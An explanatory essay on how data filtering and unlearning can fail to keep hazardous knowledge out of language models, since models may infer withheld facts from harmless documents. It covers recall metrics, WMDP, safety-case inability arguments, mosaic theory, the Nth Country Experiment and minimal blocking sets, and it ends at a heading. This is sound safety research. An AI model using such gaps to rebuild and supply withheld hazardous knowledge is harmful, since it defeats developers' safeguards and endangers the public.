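# Hazardous knowledge rebuilt from harmless training documents

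## Document filters, recall and claims that a model lacks a capability

Pretraining data filtering removes selected documents from the text used to train a language model. Developers use it to keep a model from learning about dangerous subjects, such as how to make biological or chemical weapons. The method assumes that a model cannot learn what its training data leaves out. This is a fair assumption for an isolated fact, such as a password, but a less secure one for a fact that follows from other facts.

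Suppose a developer wants a model not to know that Anna is Clara's grandmother, and deletes every document that says so. A parish register listing Anna as Boris's mother and a school form listing Boris as Clara's father stay in the corpus because neither mentions a grandmother. Anyone who reads both can work out the deleted fact, and a model trained on both might too. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes the same difficulty for dangerous knowledge: censoring the training data removes explicit statements, but hints can remain scattered across many documents.

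A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous corpus and adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller collection, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Prompting does not change the weights. The user supplies a text, and the model continues it using its weights and the contents of the prompt.

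Refusal training comes after the model has learned from the corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites the view that such training often acts as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Filtering is meant to stop the capability from forming. The review also notes that a model may still get the missing information from an outside tool, such as online search, in which case the hazardous text arrives through the prompt. In the family tree example, nobody supplies the missing fact at any stage, so the model would have to work it out from what it already has.

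### How a document filter works

Most frontier laboratories use some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that several developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. Their own study is one of the fullest public accounts of filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) more briefly described experiments at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The two pipelines use different components but follow the same steps.

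A filter's designers first decide which documents it should remove, known as the target class. O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already marked as relevant to biological threats, with 66,360 general biology papers for contrast. The Anthropic team started from a "constitution", a plain-language description of the content it considered harmful. Either approach requires someone to decide how to classify material that has both good and bad uses. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tackled this problem and had used an existing benchmark as their target.

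The next step is to score every document in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues first screened roughly 410 million documents with a test that took little compute. They had a language model extract technical terms from the marked papers and kept 6,178 terms that occurred disproportionately in them. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further review, and these made up about 92% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage version of the filter sent the rest to a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a text belongs to the target class. The classifier read long documents in chunks, and the filter excluded the whole document if any chunk scored over the limit. At Anthropic, the most accurate of six scoring methods used a large model that took too much compute to run over the full corpus, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller one.

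A filter removes documents that score above a threshold chosen by its designers, and that choice can have a large effect. With a threshold of 0.0105, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier removed about 5% of the documents in the final, science-heavy part of training. A comparable filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%. A lower threshold catches more of the target class but also removes more harmless text. At Anthropic, the harmless text lost to an aggressive filter was mainly ordinary chemistry and biology.

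The developer then deletes the documents above the threshold, replaces them with the same amount of other text, and trains a new model from scratch. To measure the effect, researchers compare this model with one trained the same way on the unfiltered corpus, as both teams did. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that filtering took less than 1% of the computation for a training run, so most of the computation goes into training the models being compared.

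### What recall counts

Recall and precision measure how well a filter separates the target class from everything else. Recall is the share of target-class documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that belong to the target class. The counts below are invented.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target-class documents | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| All other documents | 1,010 | 97,990 | 99,000 |
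| Whole corpus | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Recall here is 990 / 1,000, or 99%. Precision is 990 / 2,000, or 49.5%, so about half of what the filter removed was harmless by the designers' definition. Real filters can perform similarly. The term list of O'Brien and colleagues, used alone, had a recall of about 98% on their test documents. Its precision was 58% on a test set built from the expert-labelled collections, and 44% after they added ordinary web pages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter with 44% precision at 98% recall, which removed over 8% of the training data, to illustrate how hard it is to get good labels at scale.

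Nobody knows how many documents in a corpus of 400 million a filter should catch, so developers estimate recall on a labelled sample. The estimate is only reliable to the extent that the sample resembles the corpus. The expert-labelled collection in the *Deep Ignorance* study consisted almost entirely of scientific papers, although the same knowledge could also appear in a lecture transcript or an exam. The researchers widened the sample by having a language model rewrite papers in those forms. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated artificial ones. When they added the scoring method that did best on these documents as a second stage, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. The team suspected that real training documents differed from the artificial ones.

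Even a perfect estimate of recall covers only the top row of the table. The ten documents in that row's "Kept" column belong to the target class, but the filter missed them. The 97,990 documents below them are outside the target class, so recall does not count them. In the family tree example, recall was 100% because the developer found every document that named Anna as a grandmother. The parish register and the school form did not affect that figure because both were in the lower row.

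Compositional leakage is hazardous capability that a model gains by combining or reasoning from documents outside the target class. A more accurate classifier misses fewer target documents but does not address this leakage. It could even make the leakage slightly worse, since an imprecise filter sometimes removes a premise by accident. Widening the target class to include the premises would address the leakage. For a family tree, this means removing two documents, but for a branch of science the premises may be textbooks, and removing them would make the model much less useful.

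The two kinds of leftover are sometimes hard to tell apart. The token-filtering study cites data-cleaning work that found unwanted passages inside otherwise harmless documents. A long article with one dangerous paragraph counts as a missed document only if the filter's designers include it in the target class. Otherwise, it falls outside their accounting. The study also mentions that early language models sometimes gained knowledge seemingly absent from their training data. In such cases, the model may have inferred the knowledge or learned it from a stray sentence that nobody noticed.

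*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image-generating models still produced some unsafe output after training on a pool in which a labelling tool had found no unsafe images. The paper rejects the explanation that the tool had missed some, because the unsafe output persisted when the safety filter was changed. This is suggestive, though different filters can miss the same images, and producing an unsafe picture is different from knowing a technical fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, and adds that the relation between the contents of training data and the capabilities that emerge is not yet fully understood.

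### Inability arguments

A developer may want to use a filter's recall as evidence of safety. In industries where failure can kill, operators often present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

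*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI and distinguished four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even when someone pushes it to. A control argument is that outside restrictions, such as monitoring, keep the system safe even if it might be capable of harm. Trustworthiness arguments are based on the system's reliably good behaviour, and deference arguments are based on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility.

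Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that inability arguments are the simplest of these to understand, and developers largely relied on them at the time. They have become harder to sustain as models improve. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" that one of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training who sought weapons of mass destruction. Filtering is attractive because it might preserve an inability argument for one subject in a model that is very capable at everything else. Clymer and colleagues saw some merit in removing knowledge, because certain plans require specific facts however able the system is. But they rated such an argument as moderate at best, since many harmful strategies do not depend on specific facts.

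*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is not capable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. Filtering alone can hardly support such a demanding claim, because a filtered model can still use hazardous text that a user puts in the prompt. A filter might support the more modest claim that the model cannot supply the hazardous knowledge from its own weights.

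To argue that a system is unable to cause harm, a developer typically assembles a red team, a group that acts as the attacker. The team lists ways of causing harm and devises safer tasks that the system would have to master before it could carry them out. If the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, the developer infers that it could not cause the harm either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument, dividing the broad claim into "red lines" that the system must not cross, and warns that the sketch might not be sound even for near-term systems.

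Goemans and colleagues call the central move substitution, meaning that a claim about a test replaces a claim about the world. Substitution needs a supporting claim that the test is representative. They also recommend listing defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. Compositional leakage is a defeater for an argument based on filtering, because the model can have the capability even if the recall figure is correct. Clymer and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which a system that keeps learning from conversations with biology professors infers steps it previously lacked.

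### WMDP-Bio and the use of proxies

Because publishing an exam on how to build weapons would be dangerous, researchers use a proxy benchmark, a test of less sensitive knowledge that stands in for the hazardous knowledge. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, partly because existing tests were private and covered few routes to harm. Its questions concern precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. If that knowledge were the recipe for an alloy, the questions might cover the research that led to it (a precursor), a similar but harmless alloy (a neighbour) or the furnace used to make it (a component).

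EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit's summary of the filtering study it led, explains that the researchers could be fairly transparent about data and results because they tested proxy knowledge that was not unsafe in itself.

WMDP originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions. Later work uses a smaller set, and *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers six topics, from the history of biological weapons to laboratory techniques in virology. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25% accuracy.

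A model with no hazardous knowledge might still score well above chance on a multiple-choice test, so correcting for this matters to any claim that a model lacks such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They then showed three language models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 items. Removing those items left 868 for a more robust version. For a second version, they hid the list of options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. This version excluded 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view.

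The test covers only factual knowledge, while a real attempt to cause harm may also require interpreting images, using tools and carrying out a long plan. Li and colleagues state that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. They regard a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help. That inference is weaker for leakage, because the test asks questions one at a time and compares the probabilities of ready-made answers, which gives the model no room to write out intermediate reasoning. A model might therefore fail the test even if it could work out the missing facts in several steps.

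The filter and the test also share sources, because O'Brien and colleagues defined the target class partly with papers that experts had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. A drop in the score therefore mainly shows that the filter removed the sources of the answers. It is also some evidence against leakage, because a model that had rebuilt those facts in readily usable form would have kept its score. It is much weaker evidence about conclusions that no question covers.

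A developer might thus correctly report 99% recall and a near-chance score on WMDP-Bio for a model that can still assemble part of what the filter was meant to withhold. Can a recall figure support a claim that the capability is absent, and if so, under what further conditions? How can anyone measure compositional leakage when it comes from documents that the filter's designers had good reason to keep?

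## When harmless documents are hazardous together

A reader can't learn that Anna is Clara's grandmother from the parish register or the school form alone, but can from the two together. If that fact stands in for hazardous knowledge, the two documents form a jointly hazardous set, meaning that each is harmless alone but together they supply hazardous knowledge. The set is also minimal, because removing either document removes the hazard. Adding a weather report would leave the set jointly hazardous but no longer minimal, because the report could be removed without removing the hazard.

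Let K(S) be everything that a given reader, human or model, can learn from a set of documents S, and let h be the hazardous item. S is jointly hazardous if K(S) contains h but K({d}) does not contain h for any document d in S. It is minimal if, in addition, removing any one document from S also removes h from K(S).

Most facts appear in more than one document. Suppose a family Bible also names Anna as Boris's mother, and a passport application also names Boris as Clara's father. There are now four minimal sets, because either record of Boris's mother works with either record of Clara's father. Deleting the parish register breaks only two of them. The developer has to delete both records of one fact to break all four. More generally, if a conclusion needs k facts and each fact appears in m documents of its own, there are m^k minimal sets, and deleting the m documents that contain one of the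 facts breaks them all. Three facts in ten documents each make 1,000 sets, but ten deletions are enough to break them. This count is optimistic, because the developer may not find all ten documents and other facts may lead to the same conclusion.

### Aggregation and inference

Designers of secure databases faced this problem decades before large language models. Their systems let a user see some data and withhold the rest. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes the difficulty with two sets. UNKNOWN contains the data that a user is not permitted to know, and KNOWN contains what the user does know, including any facts from outside the database. Each query enlarges KNOWN, and security fails once the two sets overlap. This can happen even if the system never releases a forbidden record, because the user can work it out.

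InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* illustrates this with salaries. A company pays new analysts between $50,000 and $60,000 if they have a bachelor's degree, and between $60,000 and $70,000 if they have a master's. A user can query only the total payroll. Two analysts join, and the total rises by $135,000. One analyst of each kind would cost at most $130,000, so both must have master's degrees. (InformIT's own figure is a rise of exactly $130,000, which leaves one borderline combination possible.)

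Inference means drawing a sensitive conclusion from items that are not themselves sensitive. In aggregation, the collection is sensitive although no single item is, even if the reader concludes nothing beyond what the items state. In *NCSC Technical Report*, Ashby, Jajodia and Smith addressed both problems together for people building secure databases.

Officials who handle state secrets make a similar distinction. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US secrecy rules first published in much the same form in 1992, quotes a 1959 bulletin from the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to the bulletin, ordinary technical data may reveal a secret once a reader connects them with a particular programme, which is close to inference. Shipping records may each cover a trivial amount of material, but enough of them reveal a significant total. This is closer to aggregation,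 although adding up the records is itself a small inference.

The chapter also discusses a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. The rule leaves unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or of 498, is classified. A filter's designers would face the same difficulty. Removing one premise breaks an inference, but removing one silo from the list leaves 499, which is hardly safer than 500, so the designers would have to choose a threshold. If they decided that 400 locations were hazardous, every selection of 400 would be a minimal set, and they would have to delete 101 locations to get below the threshold.

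### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1986 that published research can contain a conclusion that nobody has published, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, reviewed ten years of work on the idea and described its basic pattern. One set of studies shows that a factor A changes a bodily condition B, and another shows that B influences a disease C. Anyone who reads both could conclude that A might influence C. Swanson and Smalheiser called such literatures complementary. If neither literature cites the other, and no article has cited them together, the connection may have gone unnoticed.

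In Swanson's first example, A was dietary fish oil and C was Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold can stop the flow of blood to the fingers. One of several links between them was blood viscosity, or thickness. Some researchers had found that a component of fish oil can lower it, and others had reported that it was abnormally high in Raynaud's patients. Swanson compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help these patients. Together, the articles suggested that fish oil might treat Raynaud's syndrome.

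Researchers at Albany Medical College soon reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients. Swanson (1989) cited it as support for his method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. According to the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks of fish oil. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, benefited. In that group, the researchers could no longer induce an attack in five of 11 patients taking fish oil, compared with one of nine taking olive oil.

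Later evidence was less encouraging. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled the randomised trials of several treatments for Raynaud's, including three trials of essential fatty acids, which include those in fish oil. It found no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements, but it judged most of the 20 trials it covered to be of poor quality, so the question remained open. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) therefore overstates the evidence when it describes Swanson's hypothesis as later confirmed by clinical research.

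Swanson and Smalheiser joined two literatures to draw attention to a possible connection between A and C that was worth investigating, and did not claim to have proved it. The family tree example is misleading here because its two records are enough to establish the conclusion, while two bodies of experimental research often yield only a hypothesis that someone then has to test. Anyone who calls a set of papers jointly hazardous should specify whether the papers supply a working method or only a promising lead.

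The number of possible combinations also makes useful ones hard to find. A corpus of 410 million documents, about the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered, contains roughly 84 quadrillion pairs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that most paths between concepts in large knowledge networks are scientifically meaningless. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the concepts connected with Raynaud's by the number of relationships they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. It came 1,512th under a more elaborate statistical measure.

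The search is much easier for someone who already knows both ends of the connection. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) started with both Raynaud's and fish oil and excluded every article that belonged to both literatures. The titles of the remaining articles contained 4,554 distinct terms for Raynaud's and 1,059 for fish oil. Only 27 terms appeared on both lists, including "blood viscosity". A filter's designers can likewise work backwards from a hazardous conclusion they know to the documents that lead to it, but they can't do this for a conclusion that nobody has yet drawn.

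*The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists several forms of undiscovered knowledge besides the A-B-C form, including a refutation hidden in the literature and the cumulative evidence of many weak findings. This cumulative evidence combines features of inference and aggregation. The conclusion goes beyond what any individual paper states, but no single paper is essential to it, so a filter could remove several papers and make the conclusion only a little less certain.

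### Classified compilations and mosaics

US secrecy rules recognise that harmless items can be sensitive together. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and is not otherwise revealed by the individual items. NASA's regulation *Compilation* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the rule and defines a compilation as "an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items of information". An earlier executive order contained the same provision, and while it was in force, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

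The rule requires a new association or relationship, so it fits inference better than aggregation. A complete list of silos would qualify only if its completeness counted as a new association or relationship.

*Classification of Compilations of Information*, which predates the 2009 order, argues that officials should not classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary can gather the same items, and futile secrecy damages the credibility of the whole classification system. The chapter appeals to what some officials call the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information into pieces that are all unclassified. If a compilation does reveal a secret, an official probably misjudged one of the pieces, and the remedy is to classify that piece.

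One of the chapter's supporting arguments is that releasing an unclassified item causes no damage, so releasing any number of them causes none. This argument is weak because it assumes that the damage from a collection is the sum of the damage from its parts, which is false of a jointly hazardous set. The keystone principle still holds, and it applies easily to filter design. If the documents outside the target class jointly supply the hazard, the target class should include at least one of the facts needed for it. The argument about futility applies less to training data than to state secrets, because a developer who deletes a public document from a corpus keeps it from the model during training, even if everyone else can still read it.

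The idea that an adversary can assemble harmless pieces into a revealing picture is often called the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a US appeals court described intelligence gathering as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. The description is plausible, but an official can use it to withhold almost anything. The official can claim that some dull document would complete an unnamed adversary's picture of an unspecified secret. If a critic cannot find the picture, the official can answer that the adversary has other pieces, or refuse to describe the picture because doing so would reveal the secret. This makes the claim unfalsifiable.

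Courts have sometimes deferred to the government on whether individually unclassified information can be withheld as a set. In one case recounted in the chapter, a reporter asked the US Army for ratings of its 168 major combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified, and a trial court ordered the release of all of them, reasoning that different people could request them one at a time. In 1982 an appeals court reversed the decision, relying on statements from three generals and holding that the Army deserved great deference in interpreting its own regulation.

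A mosaic claim can be more specific, as a 1978 case shows. The National Security Council had refused to release the titles of certain policy memoranda, including the unclassified ones, arguing that a foreign analyst could learn from the titles as a whole which issues worried the United States and how it reacted to events. The court accepted this but left open a future request for an edited list of the unclassified titles in scrambled order. In the chapter's reading, the dates and sequence had added the sensitive information. The claim therefore identified what an analyst could conclude and, at least roughly, what to remove to prevent it.

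A developer who calls a set of documents jointly hazardous should be able to state the conclusion, list the documents and show that the set is minimal, meaning that the conclusion can't be drawn if any one document is removed. Anyone can publish this whole demonstration when the example is a family tree, but the list of documents for a real hazard may be too sensitive to print.

### The Nth Country Experiment

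In the 1960s, US officials feared that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and they called the next, unknown one the "Nth country". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California wanted to know what a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could achieve with access only to unclassified technology. From May 1964 to April 1967, it asked recent graduates to design such a weapon on paper.

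The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified records, has published the readable parts of the official reports. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to avoid classified information, but they could read anything in the open literature, including unclassified reports in the laboratory's own library, and could get unclassified computing and technical help. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, so that nobody could accidentally confirm an idea by looking surprised.

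The work took about three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned. Dobson and Selden completed their final draft report in December 1966, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design the following April. They learned the result only after their last briefing there, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the summary report, told them that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", which Dobson recalled as comparable to Hiroshima.

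The result is strong evidence that people can assemble a major secret from openly available documents, but there are reasons not to generalise too far. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that it could be done, which their wartime predecessors had not known.

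It is also unclear how much of the success came from combining harmless documents. The summary report discusses "possible security leak[s]" that the physicists noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature, but government reviewers have blacked out the details. If some publications contained material that officials should have classified, they are like hazardous documents that a filter missed. The success would then be partly due to these missed documents, and nobody without access to the full report can separate their effect from that of combining harmless ones.

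The reviewers also removed the bibliography and every discussion of the open publications that the physicists had used. Those publications were unclassified, so the reviewers must have wanted to protect the selection itself. Over three years of informed reading, the physicists had narrowed a large public literature to a short list. *Classification of Compilations of Information* offers a rationale for protecting such a list by distinguishing a mere collection from one to which an expert has added substance, for instance by choosing the reliable sources.

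### Textbooks and very large sets

The physicists on the project had studied ordinary textbooks for years before they opened their first technical report. Whether those textbooks belong to the jointly hazardous set depends on what we assume the reader already knows. For example, a dictionary definition of "grandmother" belongs to the set only if the person reading the parish register and the school form doesn't already know the word.

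Adding the reader's background knowledge, B, to the definition makes this explicit. A set S is jointly hazardous relative to B if a reader who starts with B can work out the hazardous knowledge from all of S but not from any single document in it. For an official classifying state secrets, B is large. *Classification of Compilations of Information* advises officials to assume that whoever receives an item is an expert who knows everything already released on the subject. For a model trained from scratch, B is empty, because the model learns even the meanings of words from the corpus. Taken literally, the definition then puts textbooks and dictionaries into nearly every jointly hazardous set.

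Developers can avoid this by treating general science as background and asking which further documents would be hazardous when combined with it. This is reasonable if they intend to keep the textbooks anyway. It does not help if the background is enough by itself, because there are then no further documents to remove. Whether a capable model can rebuild hazardous knowledge from general science alone is partly an experimental question.

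Whether a long text counts as one hazardous document or as a jointly hazardous set can depend on how it is divided. If a local history quotes the parish register in its second chapter and the school form in its ninth, the book supplies the grandmother fact on its own and is a hazardous document. If a website publishes each chapter as a separate page, the two quotations are split between two harmless documents. A filter that reads a long document in chunks, as O'Brien and colleagues' classifier did, might pass the book either way, because no single chunk contains both facts. The US Department of Defense marks the classification of each paragraph separately, and *Classification of Compilations of Information* suggests that this practice makes officials overlook connections between paragraphs.

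The rules for membership are loose enough that nearly every document may belong to some jointly hazardous set. A filter therefore cannot use membership alone to decide what to remove. Suppose a conclusion needs three facts, which appear in 2,000,000, 40,000 and 12 documents respectively, with no overlap. All 2,040,012 documents belong to at least one minimal set, but deleting the 12 that contain the rarest fact breaks every set. Counting the documents that contain each fact shows where a small deletion is enough.

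A filter's designers would also need to know what else the model would lose if they removed those 12 documents, and whether it could still reach the conclusion another way. If each of the three facts appears in millions of useful documents, the designers must either damage the model's general knowledge or accept that filtering will not prevent the inference. The concept is still important for understanding the hazard in this case, although it does not identify files to delete.

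### Tacit knowledge

Someone who has the right documents may still be unable to do what they describe. Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people learn through practice and contact with others and find hard to write down. Frank made a similar point in his introduction to the Nth Country briefings. He thought a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but transferring understanding was much more difficult. The National Security Archive connects his remark with a 1995 article by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on the tacit skills of weapons designers. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) adds that a paper design is a very small part of obtaining the materials and building the device, and that the three physicists did not build anything.

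One objection is that a jointly hazardous set of documents supplies only written knowledge, while causing harm also takes practical skill. This is a good reason not to equate leaked knowledge with a completed weapon, but it applies equally to the documents that filters target, since reading an explicit protocol doesn't give someone practical skill either. Knowledge that is worth filtering when one document states it is still hazardous when several documents together imply it. Some readers also have the skill already and lack only a particular piece of information, which may matter a great deal to them.

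A model might also help people acquire the skill, for instance by answering questions while they work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks that together modelled a complex biological workflow. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training and an introduction to language models, but no instruction in the tasks. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

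The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the language model group did (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 people would succeed without a language model, about 14 would succeed with one, with an interval of 7 to 26. The data are therefore compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect or a substantial benefit.

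The model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group, which suggests that the models helped people get started. Both groups still rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues thought that watching a demonstration might teach some laboratory skills better than text does.

The trial partly supports the tacit-knowledge objection. Everyone in the internet group could consult a vast number of documents, and more than nine in ten still failed to complete the core sequence. But lack of manual skill was only part of the reason. On one task, the models often gave wrong technical answers, which is a failure of explicit knowledge. On another, where the researchers had expected novices to struggle without a mentor, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Hong and colleagues saw this as a challenge to the assumption that reliance on tacit knowledge would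 make the task difficult.

A null result from a trial of this size is weak evidence of no effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also did not compare filtered with unfiltered models, so it does not measure compositional leakage.

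The trial also cannot show how much later models would help the same people. Most participants used models released by mid-2025, and newer ones arrived only in the final weeks. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology systems have since reduced some of the relevant errors. Novices may also become better at using these tools. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although several tasks depended on what people could see. The researchers warned against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The upper bound of 2.62 applies to beginners using mid-2025 models, so a larger effect from a later model would not contradict it.

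## What the remaining facts imply

A developer who keeps the parish register and the school form also keeps everything that follows from them, including the grandmother fact. To withhold that fact, the developer must also find the information that implies it and remove enough of it that the fact no longer follows. The same problem arises in machine unlearning, which edits a model after training to remove selected knowledge, usually because retraining without the unwanted data would take too much computation. Most methods target only the unwanted fact itself. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls the result superficial if the fact can still be deduced from what the model retains. The paper proposes a stricter standard, deep unlearning, which requires removing enough related knowledge to prevent that deduction.

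### Facts, rules and deductive closure

Wu and colleagues write a fact as two objects and the relation between them. For example, (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. A rule lets a reader infer one fact from others, as in their main example:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The letters can stand for any people.

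The deductive closure of a set of facts F under a set of rules R, written Ω(F, R), is everything a reader can derive from F by applying the rules repeatedly, since one conclusion can serve as a premise for another. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains F and to which the rules add nothing new. For example, if Camila's child is Wyatt and Hugo's brother is Wyatt, a reader can use one of the rules to conclude that Hugo is also Camila's child.

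Suppose a model holds three facts: Camila's child is Wyatt, Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. A developer removes the first fact, the target, but the other two still imply it through the rule, with Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z. If U is the set of removed facts, the target is deeply unlearned only if it lies outside Ω(F \ U, R), the closure of the facts that remain.

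### Minimal blocking sets

The developer can block this derivation by removing either of its premises along with the target.

| Facts removed | Facts retained | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Marriage, paternity | Yes |
| Target, marriage | Paternity | No |
| Target, paternity | Marriage | No |
| Target, marriage, paternity | None | No |

The last option removes more than it needs to. Wu and colleagues call the two in the middle minimal deep unlearning sets, or minimal blocking sets for short. Removing such a set blocks the target, but only if all of it is removed.

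A minimal set of facts to remove is not always the smallest one. Suppose the model also holds the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila, and a further rule derives "husband" from "wife". Blocking the target through the marriage now means removing three facts: the target itself and both records of the marriage. Blocking it through the paternity still takes two. Both sets are minimal because neither would work if any fact were left out of it.

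A blocking set must contain at least one fact from every set that jointly supplies the target, so ten deletions could break a thousand such sets if all the sets relied on the same fact. Logic does not determine which premise to give up. A developer might prefer to remove the fact about the marriage, the one about paternity, or whichever has fewer other uses.

### Recall over a blocking set

To score an unlearning method, Wu and colleagues measure how much of a minimal blocking set it removed:

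Recall(U) = max |U ∩ M| / |M|, over all minimal blocking sets M

The vertical bars denote the number of facts in a set. The formula uses the blocking set that the method came closest to removing, because removing any one blocking set is enough.

A filter's recall is instead the share of documents in the target class that it removes. If that class consists of documents that state the target, a filter that deletes them all has a recall of 100%. In the example with three facts, the same deletion removes only one of the two members of a blocking set, so its recall over that set is 50%. The other member is a harmless fact about a marriage or a father, which the filter's designers had no reason to put in the target class.

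A method can score high on recall and still leave the target derivable, because only a recall of 1 blocks the derivation. In the version with two marriage records, a method that removes the target and the "wife" record has removed two-thirds of one blocking set. The target still follows from the "husband" record and the paternity, just as it would if the method had removed only the target.

Wu and colleagues pair recall with accuracy, which measures what share of the facts outside the best-covered blocking set the model retains. A method that removed one minimal blocking set and nothing else would score 1 on both.

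### Searching for blocking sets

Computing this recall exactly can be NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method grows explosively with the size of the problem in the worst case. For example, if a method removed only the target, its recall is 1 divided by the size of the smallest blocking set, which is the smallest set of facts that breaks every derivation. That set is hard to find because a single fact may break several derivations, so a choice that looks good locally can be a poor one overall. Even with only 20 separate derivations of two premises each, there are 2^20, or about a million, minimal ways to break them all.

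Wu and colleagues therefore search at random. Their procedure starts with the target on a list of facts to remove. It finds every way to derive the target and, for each derivation that the list does not yet break, adds one premise chosen at random. That premise may itself follow from other facts, so the procedure repeats these steps for each added premise until no derivation is left to break. It then goes back through the list and restores any fact it can without making the target derivable again. The remaining list is a minimal blocking set.

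Repeating the search with different random choices yields different sets. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 sets. The search may still miss the set that an unlearning method covered best, which would make the estimated recall too low.

### The 2024 experiment

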